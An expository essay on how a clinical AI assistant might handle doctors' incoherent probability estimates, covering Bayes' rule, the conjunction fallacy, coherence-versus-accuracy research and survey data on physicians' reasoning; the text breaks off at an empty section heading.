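# What a clinical AI assistant should do when a doctor's probability estimates are incoherent

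## What makes a doctor's risk estimates incoherent

A doctor's risk estimates are the probabilities the doctor gives to diagnoses, test results and outcomes, such as a 20% chance that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung or a 5% chance that an operation will kill the patient. These estimates are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, and incoherent otherwise. For example, a surgeon might tell one colleague that a patient has a 70% chance of surviving an operation and tell another that the chance of death is 50%. The two chances should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about the patient.

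Software can run the same check. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. A clinical AI assistant is decision support that reads the patient's record or converses with the doctor. It is now usually built on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text that answers in ordinary language. Its designers must decide whether it should do nothing, point out the conflict, or suggest another number when the doctor's estimates conflict. That decision depends partly on what kind of fault incoherence is, which takes some arithmetic to explain.

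### A case in numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a patient has chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung, and puts its probability at 20%. This is the pretest probability, the probability of disease before anyone knows the test result. The doctor then orders a test, which comes back positive. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of people with an embolism test positive, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that 80% of people without one test negative.

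In a group of 1,000 such patients, 200 have an embolism, and 180 of them test positive. Of the 800 without an embolism, a fifth, or 160, also test positive. That makes 340 positive results, 180 of them from patients with an embolism, so the post-test probability (the probability of disease given the test result) is 180 divided by 340, or 52.9%.

Doctors who do this calculation usually use odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive result, it equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity, here 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Multiplying 0.25 by 4.5 gives odds of 1.125, and converting back to a probability gives 1.125 ÷ 2.125, again 52.9%.

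The doctor says 85%. The odds of an 85% chance are about 5.67, which is 22.7 times the odds of the doctor's starting estimate of 20%. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) did this division for 553 primary care practitioners and called the result an imputed likelihood ratio, meaning the strength that a doctor has given to the test, knowingly or not. An imputed ratio of 22.7 is about five times this test's actual likelihood ratio. With 90% sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of about 96% to produce it. With 80% specificity, even a test that caught every clot could raise a 20% chance to no more than 55.6%.

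The 85% estimate is incoherent only in combination with the doctor's other estimates. A doctor who had started with a higher probability, or who thought the test was more specific, could have reached 85% without any conflict. Which estimate the doctor should revise is a separate question.

Whether the conflict matters for the patient depends on what the doctor would do at each probability. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, describe a widely recommended approach with two cut-offs. The doctor does not treat below the lower one, tests further between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. If no further test is available, there is a single treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. If that threshold were 60% for this patient, the doctor would prescribe treatment at 85% but not at 52.9%. If it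 were 30%, the doctor would prescribe it at either probability. Witteman and colleagues add that the approach is valid only if the doctor's estimate is a true probability, reasonably accurate and unbiased.

### Four rules

A doctor's probability estimates are coherent if one could fill an imaginary ward with patients so that the proportions matched every estimate. Formally, a list of estimates is coherent if a single probability measure over all the possibilities yields every number on it (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007, *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*).

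The probability that two events both happen cannot be higher than the probability of either one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, and they named violations of it the "conjunction fallacy". A lung specialist commits the fallacy by estimating a 50% chance that a nodule is cancerous and a 70% chance that a biopsy will find cancer in it, since a biopsy can find cancer only if it is there. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* (Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin, 2022) tested lung specialists with a nodule case of this kind, and obstetricians with a case about a baby whose brow leads during labour. A vaginal delivery in that case requires the baby to turn and then be delivered successfully from the new position. A real birth prompted the study. The counselling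 had included the same error, and the child died of injuries from a prolonged labour.

The conjunction rule sets only an upper limit on the probability that both steps succeed. If the doctor's second figure is the chance that step two succeeds given that step one has, the only coherent estimate for the whole sequence is the product of the two figures. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who rates each step at 70% and the whole sequence at 69%. Software that checked only for conjunction fallacies would not flag this estimate, although the product is 49%.

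The probabilities of diagnoses that exclude one another and cover every possibility must sum to 100%. A doctor who believes exactly one diagnosis is the cause, but gives pneumonia 50%, embolism 40%, heart failure 30% and "something else" 10%, has assigned 130% in total. Part of the problem is how people judge vague options. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested on physicians the hypothesis that people give an event a higher probability when its description lists specific possibilities. A doctor might give "something else" 10% as a single item but 25% once those other possibilities are listed, and so assign two probabilities to the same event.

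Under Bayes' rule, the probability of disease after a test result should equal the probability the doctor previously gave to disease assuming that result. The jump from 20% to 85% breaks this rule, and so does failing to update at all. A negative result on the same test has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125, so it should lower a 20% estimate to about 3%. A doctor who stays at 20% has treated the test as uninformative.

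The order in which a doctor learns the evidence should not affect the final estimate. A doctor is incoherent if they reach 40% after hearing of recent surgery and then a normal oxygen reading, but 25% after hearing the same two facts in reverse order. Under Bayes' rule, likelihood ratios multiply, and their product is the same in either order. Findings are sometimes linked, so that one adds less once the other is known. This changes the size of each step but not the end point, which depends on how often the two findings occur together in people with the disease and in people without it.

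### Coherence and accuracy

Accuracy is how close an estimate comes to the truth or to the observed frequency, and it differs from coherence. Suppose that 20% of patients like the one above have an embolism, and 52.9% of those who test positive do. One doctor estimates 2% before the test and 8.4% after a positive result, which obeys Bayes' rule exactly, but both estimates are far too low. A colleague who says 20% and then 55% is almost right, although the second estimate is incoherent with the first because it is two percentage points higher than Bayes' rule allows.

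Practitioners in the survey by Morgan and colleagues came close to the first pattern when they judged a patient with bacteria in the urine but no urinary symptoms. Their median estimate of infection before the urine culture was 20%, far above the evidence range of 0 to 1%. After a positive culture, their median estimate was 80%, while the evidence supported 8.3% at most. Yet their median imputed likelihood ratio for a positive culture was 9.0, the same as the published figure. An assistant that checked only whether the two estimates fitted the test would have found little wrong with the typical answer.

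Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, but Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) point out in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* that perfectly accurate estimates must be coherent, since numbers that all match reality are consistent with one another. An incoherent set therefore contains at least one error, even if nobody can tell which estimate is wrong or by how much. This makes coherence useful at the bedside, where the true probability is unknown and the outcome has yet to happen.

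Older studies found little evidence that less coherent people are also less accurate. Zhu and colleagues cite one in which greater expertise made doctors' estimates more accurate but no more coherent, and another in which professional economists answered questions about prostate cancer and medical testing, and coherence had a near-zero correlation with accuracy. In their own experiments, they asked 268 people, from poker novices to dedicated players, for the frequencies of card combinations and of formally identical draws from an urn. They measured coherence on one set of questions and accuracy on another, so that noise in a single set could not create a link. Of the 30 correlations in each group, 25 were significantly positive among novices, 16 among occasional players and 27 among experts, and none was significantly negative. They argue that the link is real but often weak, and that the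 earlier studies probably could not detect it. Unlike patients' risks, the odds in cards are known, so the result is only a reason to expect some connection in medicine.

### Why coherence is held to matter

The older defence of coherence is about betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who gave "coherent" and "incoherent" their technical sense in 1937, identified a person's degree of belief with the price at which that person would buy or sell a bet. The lung specialist who gave 50% for cancer and 70% for a biopsy that finds it should therefore be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the biopsy finds cancer, and to sell for 50 cents a ticket worth a dollar if the nodule is cancerous. These trades leave the specialist 20 cents down. The loss stays at 20 cents if the biopsy finds cancer, because the payouts cancel, and if there is no cancer, because neither ticket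 pays. If there is cancer and the biopsy misses it, the specialist must also pay a dollar on the ticket sold, and the loss is $1.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book.

A version of the betting argument for updating applies to the doctor in the embolism case. Someone who knew beforehand that the doctor would move to 85% on a positive result could arrange a set of dollar bets, each fair by the doctor's own probabilities when offered, that together lost the doctor about 11 cents whatever the test showed. This loss can be guaranteed only if the doctor is committed in advance to moving to 85%, not if the doctor simply finds, on seeing the result, that 85% feels right.

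One objection to the Dutch book argument is that doctors do not bet on their patients, and anyone can refuse a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* grants this, and adds that the same incoherent prices would produce a sure gain if somebody reversed the bets. It concludes that the argument exposes a defect in how a person evaluates options, given some idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices, but does not prove that all incoherence is irrational. This narrower conclusion is relevant to medicine because treatment thresholds turn probabilities into actions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) point out that if software gives 70% to a claim and 60% to its denial, its next action depends on which way round somebody put the question, and the same applies to a doctor who holds that pair of beliefs about an embolism.

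The newer defence leaves money out and measures accuracy directly. Each estimate receives a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower total penalty is better. This penalty is "proper", which means that people expect to do best by stating what they really believe. For example, someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. The same penalty can be used to compare the specialist's two estimates with a rival pair of 60% for cancer and 60% for a biopsy that finds it.

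| What happens | Penalty for 50% and 70% | Penalty for 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, and the biopsy finds it | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Cancer, and the biopsy misses it | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| No cancer | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair does better in every row. Predd and colleagues proved that, under any proper penalty, every incoherent set of estimates has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the outcome, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. The idea of the proof is that the coherent sets form a solid region whose corners are the possible outcomes. An incoherent set lies outside the region, and the nearest point in the region is closer to every corner than the incoherent set is.

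The theorem guarantees that a better set of estimates exists, but it does not identify the best one or take medical knowledge into account. For example, the 60% and 60% in the table would mean that the biopsy never misses a cancer, which no lung specialist believes. A pair of 62% and 57% is also better than the doctor's estimates in every row, and it allows for some misses.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a sharper difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) recounts. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and believes heads to degree 0.7 and tails to degree 0.6. Under the squared penalty, every coherent pair certain to do better than this one puts heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, so none of them keeps 0.7, the one number the evidence supports. The sensible repair is to keep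 0.7 and lower tails to 0.3, but the two numbers alone don't show this without the evidence about the coin. A doctor whose first estimate rests on long experience and whose second was a slip is in much the same situation.

### What only looks like incoherence

All of this assumes that the estimates are about the same things at the same moment, which is often not true of estimates in a medical record.

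New information is the most likely innocent explanation for a jump like the one from 20% to 85%. Suppose the doctor examined the patient's legs between the two estimates and found one calf swollen, a sign five times as common in patients with an embolism as in those without. If the sign and the test result are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 22.5, and the correct estimate is 85%. The doctor has reasoned correctly, but an assistant that had the test result and not the examination finding would wrongly flag the estimates as incoherent.

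Diagnoses can also overlap. A patient can have pneumonia and an embolism together, so estimates of 60% for one and 50% for the other don't contradict each other. To rule out overlap in their survey of Dutch general practitioners, Witteman and colleagues asked how likely each illness was given that the patient had only one of those listed. Notes written on a busy ward don't include that condition. Different time horizons cause similar confusion. A 4% risk of death and a 6% risk of death from a clot are contradictory if both are for the coming month, but not if the first is for a month and the second for a year.

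Rounding explains small discrepancies. Arkes and colleagues noticed that their physicians often answered in round numbers such as 30% or 40%. If "20%" stands for anything from 17.5% to 22.5%, the post-test probability in the embolism case could be anywhere from 49% to 57%. A doctor's answer of 55% would therefore need no comment, but 85% is far too high for rounding to explain.

Estimates given in words are even harder to check. When Witteman and colleagues designed a scale with both words and numbers, they deliberately misaligned the two, because verbal expressions of probability have a stable order but do not correspond one to one to particular numbers. If an assistant reads "embolism likely" in a note as 70% and then finds that the doctor's own figure is 50%, the assistant's interpretation may have created the conflict.

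Most physicians judge that a patient with a pulmonary embolism is more likely to have "dyspnea and hemiparesis" (breathlessness together with weakness down one side of the body) than "hemiparesis", but they may be reading the wording differently than intended. *From is to ought, and back* (Crupi and Girotto, 2014) lists readings under which their answer breaks no rule of probability. The physicians may have taken "hemiparesis" to mean hemiparesis without breathlessness, understood "and" as "or", or not meant "probable" in the mathematical sense. Crupi and Girotto also report that Tversky and Kahneman had already addressed such worries, and that the fallacy still appeared in the more refined experiments that followed. Misreading therefore cannot explain the phenomenon as a whole, but it can still explain a sentence in a patient's notes, where no experimenter has controlled the wording.

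### Defer, flag, correct

An assistant that finds a conflict between a doctor's estimates can defer, flag or correct. Deferring means leaving the doctor's estimate alone and not mentioning the conflict. Flagging means telling the doctor that the estimates conflict, for instance that 20% before the test and 85% after it do not fit the test's sensitivity and specificity. The doctor then decides how to resolve the conflict. Correcting means offering a particular estimate, such as 52.9%, or substituting it for the doctor's.

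In practice, a flag can be hard to distinguish from a correction. An assistant that explains a conflict by showing the whole calculation also displays the 52.9% figure, whether or not it recommends that figure.

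## How often doctors' estimates break the rules of probability

The more often doctors' estimates conflict, the more often an assistant would have to choose between deferring, flagging and correcting. Nearly all the evidence comes from questionnaires in which doctors read a short written case and estimate probabilities. Incoherence is common in these studies, but its frequency and size depend heavily on the question. Most doctors give incoherent estimates for a plan with two steps, whereas doctors interpreting familiar tests give estimates fairly close to what their own beliefs imply.

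### Outcomes that need two steps

Arkes and colleagues gave their birth and lung nodule cases to 215 specialists, whom they recruited through a commercial survey panel and paid. In the first two groups, each doctor estimated the chance of the overall outcome and then, on later screens, the chance of each step. The doctors could not go back and change an answer. The researchers counted a conjunction error if the overall estimate was at least as high as the estimate for one of the steps. A tie did not count if the doctor thought the other step was certain.

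| Doctors and case | Conjunction error | Overall estimate above both steps | Average excess over the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 obstetricians, birth | 74.6% | 6.0% | 12.8 points |
| 84 lung specialists, nodule | 86.9% | 22.6% | 19.8 points |
| 64 obstetricians, birth, steps first | 70.3% | 4.7% | 18.0 points |

In all, 168 of the 215 doctors (78.1%) made the error. Only one gave exactly the product of the two steps' probabilities, so an assistant that required it would have flagged the other 214. Rounding could explain some of the ties. A doctor who gives the baby a 70% chance of turning and a 95% chance of delivery after that should say 66.5% for the sequence, and might reasonably round it to 70%. But rounding cannot explain an average excess of 13 to 20 percentage points.

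Arkes and colleagues tested a remedy on the third group of obstetricians. They asked about the individual steps before the whole sequence, because breaking a problem into parts improves other kinds of judgement. The error rate was only slightly lower than in the first group, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers concluded that the doctors either did not know the multiplication rule or did not recognise that it applied. Experience did not seem to help either, since the size of the overestimate was not significantly linked to years since qualifying.

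In the birth case, such an overestimate could lead the doctor to wait for a vaginal delivery when their own estimates for the steps would favour an immediate caesarean.

One explanation is that people average the two probabilities instead of multiplying them, giving more weight to the lower one. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version that gives the lower probability a weight of 0.8. For steps of 50% and 80%, it predicts an answer of 56%, while multiplying gives 40%. This model fitted most participants' answers better than multiplication did. The participants were students who judged draws of coloured marbles. More experience with the marbles left their overestimates almost unchanged, but memory aids that supplied the separate probabilities reduced them.

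About 12% of the doctors in the survey by Arkes and colleagues rated the sequence above both of its steps. Averaging cannot explain this, because an average never exceeds both numbers. In *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment*, Crupi, Elia and colleagues (2018) found the same double error in physicians' judgements about diagnosis and prognosis, at rates of 62% and 49% in their two surveys. They argue that physicians are guided by how strongly clinical signs and diagnoses support one another, which is different from how probable they are. If so, an assistant that checked such an answer as a probability would be misreading a measure of support.

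Doctors also break the conjunction rule when they rank possibilities without giving numbers. Msaouel, Kappos and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, surveyed 153 residents (doctors in specialist training) at eight hospitals in Athens. The residents read about an obese 42-year-old man with chest pain and a family history of coronary artery disease, and ranked six statements about him by probability. Only 31.4% ranked Huntington's disease, a rare inherited brain disorder, above the combination of Huntington's and coronary artery disease. The researchers counted the other 68.6% as violations, but they scored missing answers as wrong, so a few of these residents may have skipped the question. Residents who did well on the study's statistics questions were no less likely to make the error.

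Before the survey, Msaouel and colleagues tried the questions on seven other residents, and four of them made the error. Even after a long discussion, these residents were reluctant to accept the mathematical reading and insisted that it was far more reasonable to consider the patient's several risk factors for heart disease. An assistant that only cited the conjunction rule might get the same reply.

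### Lists of diagnoses and the order of facts

Doctors' probabilities for competing diagnoses often add up to more than 100%. *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003) reports a survey of 84 doctors who estimated the probability of each possible cause of one patient's chest pain. The totals ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%, and 65% of the doctors gave estimates that totaled more than 100%. Overlapping diagnoses may explain some of the excess, but they could hardly explain a total of 290%.

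Redelmeier and colleagues traced such totals to the way people discount possibilities that nobody has named. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other diagnoses. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and the numbers should add up to 100%. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the same possibilities came to 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

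In this experiment, one doctor's probabilities could add up to 100%, because the conflict was between the two groups. An assistant that checked only that doctor's list would find no error, even though adding three more diagnoses to it might have halved the leading estimate.

In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four prognoses for a man with a heart attack, ranging from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. The researchers assigned the prognoses at random, so coherent doctors' averages would have added up to about 100%. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students, those who estimated the chance that the same man would survive his hospital stay averaged 78%, and those who estimated the chance that he would die in hospital averaged 21%.

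Order effects are just as hard to see in one doctor's answers. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 400 family physicians a case about a young woman with pain on urinating, and 315 returned usable answers. Her history and examination pointed towards a urinary infection, while her laboratory results pointed away from one. Physicians who read the laboratory results last put the final probability of infection at 50.9% on average, compared with 59.1% for those who read the same facts with the history and examination last. The two groups' initial estimates had been within half a percentage point of each other.

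Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, had already found the same tendency to give more weight to the latest information in a case of a possible transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. It affected both more and less experienced physicians, and it made no difference whether they gave one estimate at the end or a new one after each fact. The eight-point gap in the later study is modest and would change treatment only for a patient close to the treatment threshold.

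### Test results

Early research on how doctors interpret tests used problems that supplied every number. In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) studied how physicians use mammograms (breast X-rays) to judge whether a woman has cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, 95% of the physicians gave an answer about ten times too high. The usual mistake in such problems is confusing the chance that a sick person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is sick.

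Morgan and colleagues repeated a question that Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys had made famous in 1978. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one who is ill tests positive and so do about 50 healthy people, so a person with a positive result has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer from the 553 practitioners was 95%.

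*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, November 2026) reports the answers of 30 hospital physicians to eight problems of this type. The results were still poor. Depending on the problem, between 57% and 93% of the physicians answered incorrectly. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, they did not do significantly better than a group of students. The sample is small, and on four of the problems only the calculated value, with minor rounding, counted as correct, so a sensible approximation was marked wrong.

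A wrong answer to such a problem is incoherent with the numbers it gives, which are not the doctor's own estimates. In four clinical scenarios, Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate the probabilities themselves. The table compares the median likelihood ratios implied by their answers with those from published evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the result leaves the probability unchanged.

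| Test | Positive result: implied | Positive result: evidence | Negative result: implied | Negative result: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 4.8 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mammogram for breast cancer | 44.3 | 13–33 | 1.0 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Exercise stress test for heart disease | 21.0 | 2.0–2.7 | 0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Urine culture for infection | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the errors Morgan and colleagues found are inaccuracies, not incoherence. The practitioners overestimated the pretest probability in every scenario. For pneumonia, their median estimate was 80%, against an evidence range of 25% to 42%. They also treated a positive stress test as roughly eight to ten times stronger evidence than it is. Even this need not be incoherent, because the survey did not ask what they believed about the test's sensitivity and specificity. A practitioner who believed the sensitivity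 was about 41% and the specificity about 98%, which would give likelihood ratios of 21 and 0.6, would be coherent but badly misinformed about the test.

The typical answers about the mammogram were inconsistent with each other, however accurate the test is. The median estimate of breast cancer was 5% before the test, 50% after a positive result and 5% after a negative one. The rules of probability require the pretest estimate to be an average of the two post-test estimates, weighted by how likely each result is. Here that average would be above 5% unless a positive result never happens.

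These are medians for the whole group, so the three figures may not come from the same people, but the ratios for individuals show a similar problem. At least a quarter of the residents gave the negative mammogram a ratio of 1.26 or more, meaning they thought cancer was more likely after a reassuring result. Some of the practitioners whose estimates did not change may have been unwilling to write a fraction of a percent.

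Rottman (2016), in *Physician Bayesian updating from personal beliefs about the base rate*, tested coherence directly and found better results. In his study, 214 physicians estimated the chance of bowel cancer in three versions of a case, first without a test and then after positive and negative results on four tests. They also estimated each test's sensitivity and false positive rate. Rottman could therefore compare every post-test estimate with the one Bayes' rule gives for that doctor's beliefs.

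Under Bayes' rule, if two doctors judge a test equally strong and one starts with ten times the other's odds of cancer, that doctor should also end with ten times the odds. After a positive result, the physicians' final odds differed by a factor of only about 4.6. Believing the test to be ten times as strong made their final odds about 6.8 times as high, when it should also have made them ten times as high. The physicians took both their starting odds and the test's strength into account, but gave each too little weight. Nearly two-thirds of their estimates after a positive result were higher than their own figures implied, but only about 5% of all the estimates moved in the wrong direction.

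Rottman calls these results some of the most optimistic in the literature on Bayesian reasoning. The physicians may have been even more coherent than they appear, because people report their beliefs imprecisely, and this noise makes their estimates look less closely related than they are. An assistant that compared a doctor's post-test estimate with the doctor's own view of the test would therefore find many small discrepancies and would need a way to decide which were worth mentioning.

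### From questionnaires to consultations

Doctors answered these surveys under different conditions from those on a ward. The specialists surveyed by Arkes and colleagues typically finished in two to three minutes, and their answers affected no patient. The researchers say it is unknown whether written surveys reflect what physicians do in real care. Just over half of the practitioners surveyed by Morgan and colleagues were still in residency, and none had access to the calculators and reference works that doctors can consult at work.

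Doctors seldom put numbers on their beliefs. One participant told Morgan and colleagues that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". According to a course chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, clinical diagnosis rests on intuitive, implicit estimates, and clinicians may be more consistent when asked for a decision instead of a probability. If so, surveys that require percentages make doctors' thinking look more inconsistent than it is.

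However, naming more possible diagnoses can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same case of fever and headache, followed by a remark that many diagnoses were possible. When the remark named only sinusitis, 20% of the students recommended a CT scan of the head. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026), in *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, also asked about decisions. They gave 142 surgeons eight scenarios, each with four possible responses graded by how fully they combined prior probability with new evidence. The surgeons chose the fully Bayesian response 29% of the time and the completely non-Bayesian one 9% of the time. A surgeon's reasoning in one scenario poorly predicted their reasoning in another, so an assistant could not safely classify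 doctors as coherent or incoherent. The study graded styles of reasoning and did not check whether estimates were consistent. Most of the surgeons worked in teaching posts, and the researchers suspect that surgeons in general would score lower.

Evidence from real consultations is scarce. In the best-known study, from 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked physicians in a working clinic how well various symptoms predicted pneumonia, and compared the answers with the clinic's records. Rottman points out that a doctor can make such an estimate without using the base rate of the disease, so the study is weak evidence of how doctors update. The survey figures apply best to an assistant that asks doctors for percentages, much as the questionnaires did. Such an assistant would probably find conflicts about as often, while one that only read doctors' notes would have far fewer numbers to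 compare.

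## The case for deferring to the doctor

The argument for making deference the assistant's default has four premises. Incoherence is only weak evidence that the estimate the doctor is about to act on is wrong. Doctors know things about their patients that aren't in the record. Many incoherent sets of estimates still lead to the right action. Every interruption takes some of the doctor's attention. Anyone who accepts all four should want the assistant to stay silent unless the doctor asks for a check or the conflict is likely to cause harm.

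### Incoherence as evidence of error

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) argues that coherence cannot be a universal benchmark of rationality. The paper contrasts it with "correspondence", the fit between people's beliefs or behaviour and the world, which covers accuracy as well as results such as health and survival. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does is coherent. The South African government under Mbeki held a similar belief and did not introduce a timely treatment programme, which by one estimate led to some 330,000 deaths. Someone who is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and 1% sure that it does not is incoherent, but would have treated the patients.

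The three psychologists also searched for evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off. A search on "money pumps", in which a trader repeatedly exploits somebody's circular preferences, produced 107 articles and no case of it happening to a real person. Of 1,036 articles on people whose preferences reverse when researchers ask about them differently, only four tested whether the reversals were costly. In those four, the reversals or their costs fell substantially once traders began to exploit them. The psychologists then asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for counterexamples. They received ten suggestions and thought one worth a closer look. In that experiment, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the conjunction rule, and Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with real payoffs.

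These searches support deference less than they seem to. They covered inconsistent choices, not inconsistent probabilities. The two experiments that came closest to showing harm concerned the rule that most specialists broke in the 2022 survey by Arkes and colleagues. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig warn that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that there is none. People learned to avoid losses in experiments where mistakes quickly cost them money, but a doctor who treats a patient for a clot the patient never had may not find out about the mistake.

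*Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) is the most direct test on a medical subject. For this survey, an interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. Of the 133 who took part, 123 were economists. They estimated an American man's lifetime risks of getting prostate cancer and of dying from it, and the researchers measured accuracy by comparing these estimates with published figures.

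To measure coherence, the interviewer told the men that 5% of symptomless men in their fifties have a positive result on their first PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, and that 2.5% have the disease. The men then estimated the chance of cancer after a positive result, and the chance of a positive result in a man with cancer. To be coherent, the first estimate must be half the second, because twice as many men test positive as have cancer. Answers of 34% and 68%, which are close to the published evidence, meet this condition, but so do answers of 1% and 2%.

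Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The 24 men whose answers fitted Bayes' rule exactly gave estimates that were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else, although chance could explain the gap. The two least accurate men in the sample were among those 24.

Zhu and colleagues found that coherence and accuracy rise together among poker players, and they think this survey was too small to detect a weak link. In their model, people judge a probability by recalling a few cases and counting how many fit, then move the result towards 50% because a few cases are weak evidence. A person who samples N cases, M of which fit, answers (M + 1) ÷ (N + 2). If the true probability is 20%, people who sample one case answer 40% on average, and people who sample ten answer 25%. When exactly one of three possibilities must be true, people's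 estimates for the three add up to 133% on average, rather than 100%, if they sample one case for each, and to 108% if they sample ten. Sampling more cases therefore makes people more accurate and more coherent.

When Zhu and colleagues simulated the economists' survey with this model, the underlying correlation was positive but only 0.086, and the survey had a 21% chance of detecting it. Berg and colleagues had calculated that their survey had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one-third. Both calculations can be right, in which case the survey rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The simulation assumes that economists sample cases as poker experts do, so it shows only that the survey could have missed a weak link.

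Research on forecasting gives more reason to take incoherence seriously. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) studied "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants in tournaments where thousands of people predicted world events. They gave 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates five problems that require Bayes' rule. One was a mammogram problem with an answer of about 8%, and 40% of the superforecasters came within one percentage point of it, compared with 18% of the regular forecasters and 11% of the students.

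The superforecasters may have been accurate for reasons other than coherence. They had worked in teams, while the regular forecasters worked alone, and they scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. 60% of them also got the mammogram problem wrong, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people apply rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In three forecasting tournaments, people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected. In an earlier test on 243 members of a public forecasting site, Ho and Budescu (2020) found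 a correlation of 0.41 between coherence and accuracy. This link is much stronger than the one in the simulated economists' survey, but coherence still leaves more than 80% of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

These results apply only partly to medicine, because doctors often have neither the calculable odds of card games nor the clear outcomes and scores of forecasting tournaments. *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk* (Reyna and Lloyd, 2006) compared how students and physicians with different levels of knowledge judged nine hypothetical patients. According to Zhu and colleagues, expertise improved the doctors' accuracy in this study but not their coherence. An assistant could not have used coherence to tell the experts from the novices. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) found that people's coherence on one task had limited power to predict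 their accuracy on another. Incoherent estimates about a lung nodule are therefore probably a poor guide to how accurately the same doctor judges chest pain.

Most of this research is about whether coherent people are more accurate in general, but an assistant has to assess one set of estimates. Within a set, incoherence is linked to error partly by arithmetic. If a doctor gives 70% to an embolism and 60% to no embolism, the errors in the two estimates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Collins and colleagues also distinguish between tasks where coherence is only a sign of knowledge and tasks, such as updating on new evidence, where accuracy depends on following the rules of probability.

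However, arithmetic cannot show which estimate is wrong. In the embolism case, where a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, a post-test probability of 85% is correct if the patient started at 56%. Perhaps the doctor entered 20% out of habit but would have said 56% after a moment's thought. The 85% estimate in use would then be sound, and the mistake would be in the pre-test estimate, which no longer matters. A large conflict is therefore strong evidence that at least one estimate is wrong, but much weaker evidence that the one in use is wrong.

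### What the doctor saw

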